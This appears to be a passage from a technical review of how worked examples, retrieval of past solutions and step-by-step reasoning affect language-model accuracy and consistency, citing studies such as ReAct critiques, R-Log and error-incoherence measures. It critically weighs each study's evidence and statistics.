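A system can also keep its past solutions and search them for one that fits each new request, as the planner in *Memento* does. If the match is close enough, the system may not need to generate a new answer.

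In *MistyPilot*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a small social robot. When a user asks for a story or a travel plan, a language model separates the request into a main task and its details. For example, the main task might be "plan a day trip to New York City", with "return by 7 pm" as a detail. The system converts the main task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of results that the user chose to save. It reuses the nearest result if the distance is 0.4 or less. Otherwise, it generates a new response.

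Reuse cut the average response time from 5.1 to 2.3 seconds. The saving comes from skipping a long generation, whether or not it includes a chain of thought, so it doesn't measure how well examples replace reasoning.

A short model call to extract the main task before searching was well worth making, because it made the search much more accurate. Wang and colleagues wrote five versions of each of 46 tasks, with the same main task but different wording and details. When the system searched by main task, the nearest saved result was the right one every time, with each of three embedding models. When it searched by the user's original words, it found the right one only 59% to 73% of the time.

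Agents can collect solved examples from their own work. Christianos and colleagues had an agent based on OpenChat-3.5 attempt ALFWorld tasks with several prompts, then trained the model on the best successful runs. The improved model produced better runs for the next round of training. Its success rate on tasks it had not trained on rose from 27% to 45%, 68% and then 82% over three rounds.

These runs served as training data, and the agent did not have to look them up later. They did not simply replace reasoning, because the prompts that produced them asked the model to reason. But they show that an agent can generate useful examples without a person writing them, provided that something reliably identifies its successes, as the simulated environment does in ALFWorld. Without such a check, an agent could save its mistakes and repeat them.

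### Training on reasoning but answering first

Training can make some written steps unnecessary by teaching the model what they would contribute. The obvious method is to train on pairs of questions and correct answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *R-Log* that this encourages a model to memorise past cases without learning the rules behind them.

R-Log is a model with 7 billion parameters that analyses software logs, the records that programs keep of events and errors. Its developers collected about 2,600 solved cases and used a language model to write the reasoning for each, based on 13 templates of how engineers analyse logs. They first trained R-Log to write the reasoning followed by the answer, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On a type of task absent from its training, R-Log scored more than three times as high as an earlier model that had learned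 from answers alone.

A second version, R-Log-fast, learned from the same material, but with the answer before the reasoning. In use, the software stops the model as soon as it starts to write the reasoning. R-Log-fast was five times as fast as R-Log and kept 93% of its performance.

R-Log-fast gives its answer before its reasoning, so it can't use the written reasoning to work out the answer. Any benefit from the reasoning must come from training. Plausibly, learning to produce the reasoning trains the model to pick out relevant details, such as an error code or a response time, and this also improves its direct answers.

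R-Log-fast's loss may be small compared with the benefit of training on reasoning. R-Log had an F1 score of 0.64 at detecting anomalies in one set of supercomputer logs, against 0.54 for the same base model trained only on answers. If R-Log-fast kept 93% of R-Log's score on that task, it would reach 0.59, still ahead of the model trained only on answers. But a team using this method should check it especially on unfamiliar tasks, where Liu and colleagues found the largest advantage for written reasoning over training on answers.

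### Conditions for leaving out the steps

Examples in a prompt can replace explicit reasoning only if similar solved cases exist, the system can find them, and the model can apply the rule they illustrate in one pass.

A similar case is not always enough, because a single case can fit several rules. In the List Function problem, the change from [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] to [41, 0, 89] fits both "keep everything after the first zero" and "keep the last three numbers". The second example leaves only [22], which rules out "keep the last three numbers". Similarly, neither of the shop's two orders shows what to write when an item has no colour, so the model would have to guess the convention, even with more reasoning.

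Retrieval can return a case that is similar in the wrong way. In MistyPilot, the average distance from a request to the second-nearest saved result was 0.39 with one of the embedding models, just inside the limit of 0.4. If the right result were missing from the memory, the system might often reuse the wrong one. The retrieval test can't detect this because it measures only which saved result is nearest, not whether any is near enough. A saved plan can also match the main task of a request perfectly and still get the details wrong. For example, two requests for a day trip to New York have the same main task even if one traveller has to be back an hour earlier. A system that reuses answers therefore needs to check them against the details of the new request.

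Even with perfect examples, a model may be unable to do the computation directly. One *SyntaxBench* task is to copy the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words. Examples make the task clear, but they don't help the model count thousands of characters. With four examples, no model scored above 7%, with or without thinking.

In such cases, the model can take the format from the examples and compute the value separately. If the quantity in the shop's order were the total of twenty deliveries minus returns, the two past orders would still show the model how to write the code, but it would get the number more reliably by working through the sum in writing, or by calling a calculator, before filling in the last two digits.

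## How far does step-by-step reasoning itself depend on examples?

Chain of thought began as a kind of example. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) put a few solved problems in the prompt and included the working. In one, a grove has 15 trees before planting and 21 afterwards, and the solution subtracts 15 from 21 before giving the number planted, 6. The model then wrote similar working for a new problem.

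In the same year, Kojima and colleagues got models to write out steps without any examples by adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" to the prompt (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*). Models could therefore reason without worked examples, but examples might still have taught them a better method, or just shown them how to present the answer. Later experiments suggest that what examples contribute depends heavily on the model.

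### ReAct and the household experiments

Yao and colleagues (2022) extended worked examples to agents with ReAct. A ReAct prompt contains complete runs of similar tasks, in which thoughts alternate with actions. In ALFWorld, the simulated home, a thought might be that a spray bottle is probably in a cabinet, and the next action might be to go to cabinet 1. The simulator treats a thought as an action that changes nothing, and returns "OK". With Google's PaLM model, adding thoughts to the examples raised the success rate from 45% to 71% in ALFWorld and from 30.1% to 40% in WebShop.

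*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) investigated where such gains come from by changing the position of the thoughts, their content and the choice of examples, one at a time. A later version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added results for examples without thoughts. The table shows percentage success rates in ALFWorld. Every prompt contained two examples.

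| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by empty encouragement | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
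| One example from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The GPT-3.5 models attempted 134 tasks and the other two attempted 60, so the standard errors are up to about 4 points for the GPT-3.5 scores and 6 points for the others. GPT-4's fall from 70.0% without thoughts to 26.7% with them is far too large to be due to chance. The gains from thoughts for GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude may be due to chance.

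Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the alternation of thoughts and actions nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's success. The evidence about alternation is fairly good, since all three GPT models did better with the thoughts collected at the start. With this arrangement, the two GPT-3.5 models beat their own scores without thoughts by 12 and 18 points, so reasoning can still help. But the content mattered for Claude, which lost 27 points when the researchers replaced the thoughts with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step.

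The choice of examples had the clearest effect. When both examples came from a different type of task, no model succeeded more than 7% of the time. Verma and colleagues therefore attribute ReAct's success to the similarity between the examples and the new task, which lets the model imitate an example without working out a plan.

Another possible explanation, though not for every failure, is that the examples also teach the agent the simulator's commands. In this experiment, an agent that had to heat food received examples of putting objects somewhere, which never showed the heating command. Reasoning can't reliably supply a command the agent has never seen. Other failures occurred even though the examples showed the necessary commands. A heating task includes picking up an object and putting it down, yet GPT-3.5 Instruct's success at simple "put" tasks fell from 18% to 0% when its examples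 were heating tasks. When its examples showed how to put one object away, it put two away in only 9% of cases, compared with 52% with matching examples.

Mismatched examples also hurt performance when the thoughts came first. When both examples came from another type of task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate in that format fell from 46.6% to 10.4%, still above the 1.6% in the standard format. Adding more examples did little harm if one of them matched. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 32% when given one example of each of the six task types, with the matching one last.

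### How far the critique extends

Results in ALFWorld vary considerably between studies, even for similar models. Christianos and colleagues found that adding reasoning to the examples raised GPT-3.5's success rate by about 28 points, close to the 26-point gain in the original ReAct study. Bhambri and colleagues found a loss of 7 points for one version of GPT-3.5 and a gain of 7 for another. Prompt wording and model version evidently matter, so neither GPT-3.5 study gives a general estimate of how much reasoning improves success rates.

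Output format also affects these scores. GPT-4o scored zero in ALFWorld under every prompt because it added explanations to its commands, and the simulator couldn't parse the combined text. The zeros show how strict the interface was, but they are weak evidence about GPT-4o's ability to plan.

The WebShop results add little. Bhambri and colleagues drew a new random sample of shopping requests, and no model succeeded in more than 8% of them with any prompt. They suggest that the new requests resembled the examples less than the original study's requests did, but they could not check this because they had no access to the original requests.

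Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, reached a similar conclusion about planning without a simulator. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus worked examples of varying generality for Blocksworld, a standard set of puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. The examples helped substantially only when they were very specific to the type of problem, and they helped less as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. A model that had learned the general procedure should have done better when a few more blocks were added.

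These experiments are good evidence that models from 2024 and earlier often imitated worked examples without learning a method that transferred. None of the models had training in the long reasoning that thinking modes use. Many current agents also receive a structured list of their tools, so they depend less on examples to learn which commands exist. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a mismatched example would affect a current agent.

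### Worked examples in mathematics

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked examples still improve mathematical reasoning. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the prompts differed only in their examples.

Cheng and colleagues first found a fault in the scoring. Some widely used evaluation software takes the last number in a response to a GSM8K problem as the answer. If a model boxes the correct answer, 18, and then adds a remark that ends with the number 7, the software records 7. Models given examples tended to finish with the answer, as the examples did, so the fault lowered their scores less. Examples therefore seemed to improve reasoning, but when the researchers scored the boxed number instead, the prompts without examples did best.

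They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx". Under the original scoring, the examples still helped when the question and the working were replaced and only the closing phrase that introduces the answer remained. These examples contained no method to copy, so the benefit must have come from their format.

With the corrected scoring, they tried seven ways of choosing eight examples. For recent models such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, the examples usually left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Christianos and colleagues similarly found that adding worked examples to an instruction to reason raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K by less than a point.

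Examples did clearly raise the accuracy of the weaker models Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5 1.5B is much smaller than Llama 2 7B but did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more add nothing.

Better examples made little difference. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than the traditional ones, but they rarely beat using no examples. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" hardly changed the score.

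In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The examples changed many of its answers, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. This seems to contradict the paper's inference that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

### Examples for models trained to reason

Cheng and colleagues tested only models without the training that produces a thinking mode. Worked examples can do more harm to models with that training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its model, says that few-shot prompting consistently lowers the model's performance, but gives no figures for the loss. It advises users to describe the problem and the output format without examples.

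Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, measured how much accuracy five smaller models lost when given examples. Two of the models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each test question, the researchers retrieved similar problems with long solutions by R1 and put them in the prompt. On the 2025 AIME problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, the losses were 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. The models reasoned in both conditions, although the paper calls the one without examples "direct".

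AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact losses are uncertain, but every model did worse on both tests. This is striking because the examples were close matches, and two of the models had trained on solutions in the same style.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways in which examples mislead a model. The first is that the model sometimes fails to adapt a useful method. One test question asked for ways to choose chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen neighbours on both sides. The example solved a similar problem in which no two neighbours could appear together. The model applied that stricter rule to the chairs and therefore answered a different question.

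Wang and colleagues argue that at other times a model copies steps because the test question looks like the example question. Their illustration of this is less convincing. The test question was to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the model copied the example's idea that two groups of four digits each add up to 18. That idea is correct here, although they treat it as an error. The digits add up to 36, and the number is divisible by 11 only if the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18. Any mistake must have been elsewhere, such as failing to make the last digit even.

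They also developed a method that makes the examples useful. The model compares the example with the new question, notes which techniques carry over, and then solves the question without seeing the example. This raised one 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 42.0% to 48.0%. But a majority vote over three ordinary attempts reached 46.7%, so most of the gain may have come from the extra computation. Across the three models tested this way, the method beat the vote by 1.3 to 2.7 points, less than one AIME problem is worth.

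### A conflicting result

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that worked examples usually help models trained to reason. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, five examples | AIME 2024, no examples | AIME 2024, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (Qwen) | 35.7 | 81.1 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
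| 8B (Llama) | 78.2 | 69.1 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| 14B (Qwen) | 82.9 | 89.8 | 6.7 | 33.0 |
| 32B (Qwen) | 82.7 | 83.2 | 10.0 | 43.3 |

Most of the scores without examples are suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues measured the same 7B model at 42.0% on the following year's AIME. Ge and colleagues gave the Qwen-based models a bare "Question:" and "Answer:" prompt. Many responses to competition problems then contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. On AIME, the 32B model wrote phrases such as "Wait" more than 400 times per problem, and five examples reduced that count to 2.6. The examples seem to have compensated for a prompt that made the models either skip their reasoning or repeat themselves.

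The Llama-based model received a slightly different prompt and had by far the best AIME score without examples. Examples lowered its accuracy on four of the six problem sets, including a 9-point loss on GSM8K that is too large to be chance. This fits DeepSeek's warning. Both studies also suggest that if a developer uses worked examples with these models, one is better than several. The 32B model scored 56.7% on AIME with one example, higher than with two or more.

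### What examples still supply

DeepSeek's warning is too broad for tasks where the right answer depends on a convention. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (Huang and Wang, 2025) tested the full R1 model on sorting about 550 product reviews into five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The examples contained only reviews and their labels. Accuracy rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30, then fell to 82.6% with 50.

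The fall after 30 examples may be due to the particular examples used, because the researchers drew only one random set of each size. They also chose the best number using the test reviews, which makes the peak somewhat higher than a developer should expect. But the benefit is large, and GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, gained about as much (from 71.3% to 86.6% with 40 examples). Human annotators had decided where "positive" ends and "strongly positive" begins, and neither model could work out that boundary by reasoning, just as no model could work out the shop's stock codes without seeing past orders.

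The evidence therefore suggests that models need more from examples when they answer directly than when they are trained to reason. A model that answers directly may need examples to show it the rule, the format and any local conventions. For instance, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-6.1-Terra, with its reasoning turned off, tracked positions in a network with over 80% accuracy when given 32 examples. A model trained to reason can often find the method without examples, so it mainly needs them for the format and conventions. A worked solution may lead it away from a better approach.

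In the palindrome task in *SyntaxBench*, four examples helped Qwen3.6-27B with thinking off and hurt it with thinking on, so the asymmetry appears within a single model. But this is one model on one simple task, and a model that reasons can still score high when given examples. With four examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, reached 99.8% at finding the longest string in a list.

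A proper test would give the same model answer-only examples and worked examples, with thinking on and off, on tasks that depend on a method and tasks that depend on a convention. Studies often change the thinking mode and the type of example together. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), for instance, used examples with reasoning when thinking was on and answer-only examples when it was off, so either change could explain a difference in results between the modes.

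The asymmetry is least certain for agents. Verma and colleagues tested agents without reasoning training, and the studies of models with such training used single questions and no tools. An agent's example run also contains both kinds of information. It shows which commands work and what they return, which the agent may have no other way to know, but it also shows a plan that may not suit the new task.

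## Does step-by-step reasoning make a model's answers more variable?

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. This variability is separate from average accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning can improve the average while making some answers less dependable.

Suppose a model that answers directly gets one question right every time and a second question right 20% of the time. With reasoning, the figures are 95% and 60%. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 77.5%, but the chance of getting the first question right in 25 runs out of 25 falls from 1 to

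0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

A business that only ever asks the first question is worse off with reasoning.

The outcome on the second question also becomes less predictable. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and highest when p is 50%. Raising p from 20% to 60% triples accuracy but also raises the variance from 0.16 to 0.24. If reasoning had raised p to 95%, the variance would have fallen to about 0.05. So reasoning can add variability both by causing occasional errors on easy questions and by helping the model solve hard questions only some of the time.

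### Fewer perfect scores

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured both average accuracy and perfect consistency in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They tested eight models on the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times with each prompt. They told the model to think step by step in one prompt and to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking, in another.

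The step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy for the five models without reasoning training, by between 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini (not statistically significant) and 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the share of questions they got right in all 25 trials rose only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 10.1 points. It did not change significantly for GPT-4o and fell significantly for the other three. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell by 17.2 points, or 34 of the 198 questions, although its average accuracy rose.

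Meincke and colleagues conclude that chain of thought can introduce errors on easy questions that a model would otherwise get right. These errors may be rare. A model that errs in 1% of trials has a 22% chance of missing a perfect score over 25 trials, so the perfect-score count can fall sharply while the average barely changes. The count also doesn't measure consistency on questions the model gets wrong, since giving the same wrong answer 25 times scores zero.

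The other three models were already trained to reason, so the prompt only added to reasoning they already did. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3 points on average and 13.1 points in perfect scores, while o3-mini and o4-mini showed no significant change in perfect scores. These results are weak evidence about how reasoning compares with no reasoning.

A model can also reason step by step and answer consistently, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Tang found that, of the eight models in *BrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on had the smallest relative gap between average accuracy (80.3%) and the share of questions answered correctly in every run (74.0%).

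### Different answers about the same scan

A more direct test is to check whether a model gives the same answer each time, right or wrong. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two models 1,192 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, three times with thinking on and three times with it off. They kept the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, at 0.8 throughout. The table shows percentages.

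| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Same answer in all three runs, off | Same answer in all three runs, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.12 | 72.93 | 87.08 | 78.27 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 75.87 | 76.03 | 92.53 | 91.69 |

Thinking lowered Gemini's consistency by 8.8 points, more than five standard errors. Seed's fell by 0.84 points, which could easily be chance. When three yes-or-no answers are not all the same, they split two to one, so two of the three pairs disagree. Any two of Gemini's runs therefore gave different answers, on average, to 8.6% of the questions without thinking and 14.5% with it. A doctor who asked Gemini the same question twice would have seen more contradictions with thinking, while its accuracy hardly changed.

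One possible reason for the difference between the models is the length of their reasoning. Gemini wrote 381 thinking tokens per question on average, and Seed only 75. Two models are too few to test this, but the way a model generates a chain of thought makes it plausible. Over many runs, the probability of answer a to question x is

π(a | x) = Σ π(y | x) π(a | x, y)

where the sum covers every chain of thought y the model might write. A given chain may leave the model almost certain of its answer, but another chain may make it equally certain of a different one. If nearly all chains reach the same conclusion, as they should in simple arithmetic, reasoning makes the answer more stable. If an early judgement could go either way, such as whether a faint shadow on a scan is an abnormality, the steps that follow can turn a small difference into the opposite answer.

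*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) tested open-weight models on geographic questions over ten runs and also found that thinking did not improve consistency. Qwen3-1.7B with thinking was the second least stable configuration in the study. For Hanoi, Qwen3-14B with thinking rejected a planted trap in two runs and fell for it completely in another. Models with at least 8 billion parameters varied less than half as much as those with 1 billion.

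### Less noise with chain of thought

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, report what looks like the opposite result. They ran ten prompting strategies 30 times each with the same model, GPT-4.1 Nano, on six tasks that ranged from number puzzles and short programs to Shakespearean sonnets. These are five of the strategies:

| Strategy | Average score (0 to 1) | Run noise |
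|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.13 | 3.9 |
| Chain of thought | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| ReAct | 0.30 | 4.1 |
| Vote over several chains of thought | 0.23 | 8.1 |
| Fleet of Agents (a search that develops many attempts in parallel) | 0.45 | 1.2 |

Chain of thought had a higher average and less noise than direct answering, while ReAct had slightly more noise than either.

Run noise is a normalised measure. If a strategy scores x on benchmark b in one run, its normalised score is

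z = (x − μ_b) / σ_b

where μ_b and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores on that benchmark, pooled across the systems compared. Run noise is the variance of a strategy's own z values on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. Dividing by σ_b puts easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale, but it also means that a strategy's noise depends on which other systems are in the comparison.

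The measure also hides most of the variation on individual questions, because x is the score for the whole benchmark. A model with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will usually score between 40 and 60, since lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out. Yet two of its runs will disagree on about half the questions, and it will almost never get any of them right 25 times in a row. The studies by Meincke and Hong and their colleagues would detect this variation, so their results and those of *ReasonBENCH* can both be correct. *ReasonBENCH* leaves this variation to future work. In its breakdown of the variance of individual answers, shifts affecting a whole run explained only 1.2%, but 24.8% remained unexplained, which presumably includes much of the variation on individual questions.

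A strategy can also look stable because it almost always fails. One form of tree search had the lowest average score, 0.09, and its noise of 1.8 was well below that of chain of thought.

The exact noise figures also need caution. Under the stated definition, the average across equally sampled systems should be at most about 1, but the ten published values average 3.2, so the table must use some other scale. The differences between values are also uncertain, because a variance estimated from 30 runs has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, and averaging over six benchmarks reduces this error only if no single benchmark dominates. The gap between 3.9 and 4.1 is therefore meaningless, and even the gap between 2.7 and 3.9 could be due to chance.

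### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should in principle produce identical text. Potatmitis and colleagues tested this with ReAct and two search strategies on three of the tasks. Scores usually varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. In two of the nine combinations of strategy and task, scores never varied because the strategy always got everything right or everything wrong.

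They suggest several possible causes but did not test them. One is that a provider's servers process requests in batches, which can slightly change the numerical results. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks, and all the text after that point may differ. A long chain of thought would have more points where this could happen than a one-word answer. However, the test cannot show which mode is more stable at temperature zero, because it did not include direct answering or ordinary chain of thought, and some search strategies also make random choices.

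Other simple remedies also did little for stability. Better prompts and better software for reading the answers raised the average for direct answering from 0.106 to 0.313, but run-to-run variation stayed about the same. In three newer models, more reasoning effort increased the number of tokens but did not reliably improve quality or stability. But larger models varied less, and so did search strategies on number puzzles when exact checks replaced the model's own judgement of partial solutions.

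### Splitting error into bias and variance

A model can be wrong because it consistently gives the same wrong answer or because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a way to separate these two sources of error.

The simplest version of their calculation represents an answer as a list of numbers, one for each option. The correct answer y has a 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The answer f from a single run has the same form, or it gives a probability for each option. If f̂ is the average of f over many runs, then

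y − f = (y − f̂) + (f̂ − f)

Squaring the length of both sides gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term disappears when averaged over runs, because f̂ − f averages to zero. This leaves

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + E‖f̂ − f‖²

or error = bias² + variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how far individual runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. To calculate it for a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance and divide by the total error. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means that all its error comes from inconsistency.

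Their main results use a logarithmic version. In place of the ordinary average, it uses a geometric mean, scaled so that the probabilities of all the options add up to 1:

f̄[c] = exp(E log f[c]) / Z

Here c is an option and Z is the sum of the numerators over all options. Taking logarithms for the correct option g and rearranging gives

E[−log f[g]] = −log f̄[g] − log Z

The left side is the average error, the first term on the right is the bias, and −log Z is the variance. The two versions produced similar patterns.

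### Long reasoning and large budgets

Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers per question. On the multiple-choice tests, they used ten random sets of examples and collected three answers with each set, so the variance on those tests includes the effect of changing the examples.

They first sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them. For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, errors were more incoherent on questions with longer reasoning. But models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result.

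They then compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length for that question. On GPQA, the longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. The same was true of software tasks when they measured length in actions instead of tokens. This comparison controls for question difficulty, but not for what happened during the run. A model may reason for longer because it has made a mistake, so the extra length could be a result of the inconsistency rather than its cause.

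Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets may give models more chance to backtrack and correct mistakes, but they could not check this because providers do not publish how the budgets work. An unusually long run may therefore be a warning sign even if a large budget does no harm.

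These comparisons only show how inconsistency varies among runs that involve reasoning, so they cannot settle whether reasoning makes a model more variable than answering directly.

### Why a nearly perfect model can score as incoherent

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues argued in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) that error-incoherence can give the opposite of what most people would call coherence. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' software.

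| The nine answers (A is correct) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight A, one B | 1.000 |
| One A, eight B | 0.125 |
| Four A, three B, two C | 0.997 |
| Three of each | 0.940 |

A model that gives the same answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum score for incoherence if that answer is right, but only 0.125 if it is wrong.

The geometric mean causes the extreme values. If a run picks a single letter, the other options get a probability of zero, which the software replaces with 10⁻¹² because zero has no logarithm. In the first row, the geometric mean is about 0.05 for A and 0.00000000002 for B. After scaling, almost all the weight is on A, so the bias is close to zero and the one mistake counts entirely as variance. For single-letter answers, the score is approximately

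(1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g)

where p_m is the share of runs that give the most common answer and p_g is the share that give the correct one. When the most common answer is correct, the two are equal and the score is 1. In the second row, it is (1/9) / (8/9) = 0.125.

The squared version is less extreme but has the same property. The variance is 0.20 in both of the first two rows, but the total error is 0.22 in the first and 1.78 in the second, so the ratios are 0.89 and 0.11. Error-incoherence is a valid measure of the share of error that comes from inconsistency, but a poor measure of how often a model changes its answer.

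This matters when comparing models of different accuracy. Suppose a weak model always gives the same wrong answer to each of five questions and gets five others right 60% of the time. By the approximate formula, it scores 2/7, or 0.29. A stronger model always gets the first five right and gets the other five right 90% of the time. It scores 1, even though it departs from its usual answer only a quarter as often as the weak model.

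Graham and colleagues therefore measured the consistency of three open-weight model families in four other ways, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, the largest model of each family was less inconsistent than the smallest by all four measures, but error-incoherence rose in two of the families.

The objection weakens the comparison of long and short runs less than it weakens the claim that larger models can be less coherent. Long and short runs had similar accuracy, so a larger share of error from variance probably does mean more variance. Graham and colleagues did not re-measure the comparison of long and short runs.

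They also point out that variation is not always a fault, because a question may have several reasonable readings or the model may have no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions intended to rule out both explanations, asked each one 20 times and had a language model look for contradictions. The 16 commercial models they tested took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Most ran with their reasoning mode disabled, although they could still write out steps in their replies. Comparing answers with the mode on and off for questions like these would help distinguish unreliable reasoning from harmless variation.

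### Averaging and voting

One way to reduce variability is to run the model several times and combine the results. Hägele and colleagues asked o4-mini each GPQA question 320 times, and each time the model gave a probability for every option. They then averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. This is expected for independent answers, because averaging cancels out random deviations but not a consistent preference for the wrong option.

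In *ReasonBENCH*, by contrast, voting was the noisiest of the ten strategies tested. This method, called self-consistency, generates several chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. It had three times the run-to-run noise of a single chain of thought and a lower average score.

Part of the explanation is that a vote discards information that an average keeps. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with equal probability. The average of nine runs has a ninth of the variance of one run and will usually be near 50%. A vote among nine runs is still equally likely to return either answer, so it is as variable as a single run. The 1/E rule applies to averaged probabilities, so a system that averages them and then outputs only the top option can still give different answers on repeated runs when two options are close.

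Voting works well when the model gives one answer much more often than any other. If it is right 80% of the time and there are only two possible answers, a majority vote over nine runs is right 98% of the time. But when the correct answer is less common, voting can raise both accuracy and variability. Suppose a model is right in 30% of runs and never makes the same mistake twice. In a vote over five runs, with ties broken at random, the correct answer wins about 54% of the time. The variance of correctness rises from 0.21 to 0.25 because the chance of being right is now closer to 50%.

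These effects may not explain the whole result in *ReasonBENCH*, where voting also lowered the average. Answer formats were probably part of the problem. After Potatmitis and colleagues improved the prompts and the software that reads the answers, the average for voting rose from 0.228 to 0.410, slightly above the 0.398 for a single chain. The measures also differed. Hägele and colleagues measured the variance of probabilities on each question, whereas run noise is the normalised variance of whole-benchmark scores, and a few noisy benchmarks can dominate it. Nobody has tested which of these differences made voting look so unstable.

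### When wrong answers agree

Voting depends on wrong answers being scattered. The central finding of *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) is that thinking makes them less scattered. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, eight times per problem. Both modes used the same weights, but the models could still write steps in their replies with thinking off.

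The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives six wrong answers, of which four are 12 and two are 15, there are 15 possible pairs. Six pairs match on 12 and one matches on 15, so the probability is 7/15, or 0.47. These are the averages for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Problem set | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
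| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (another mathematics competition) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Thinking raised the probability on all five sets for both model sizes. Since the models made fewer errors with thinking on, the two columns cover partly different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that each model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.12. The comparison behind the large AMC difference in the table had only seven such problems, too few to be included.

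Thinking can therefore make a model's wrong answers more consistent, even if it makes answers to some other questions more variable. Repetition is then a less reliable sign of correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer in most runs, a vote across runs will return that answer nearly every time.

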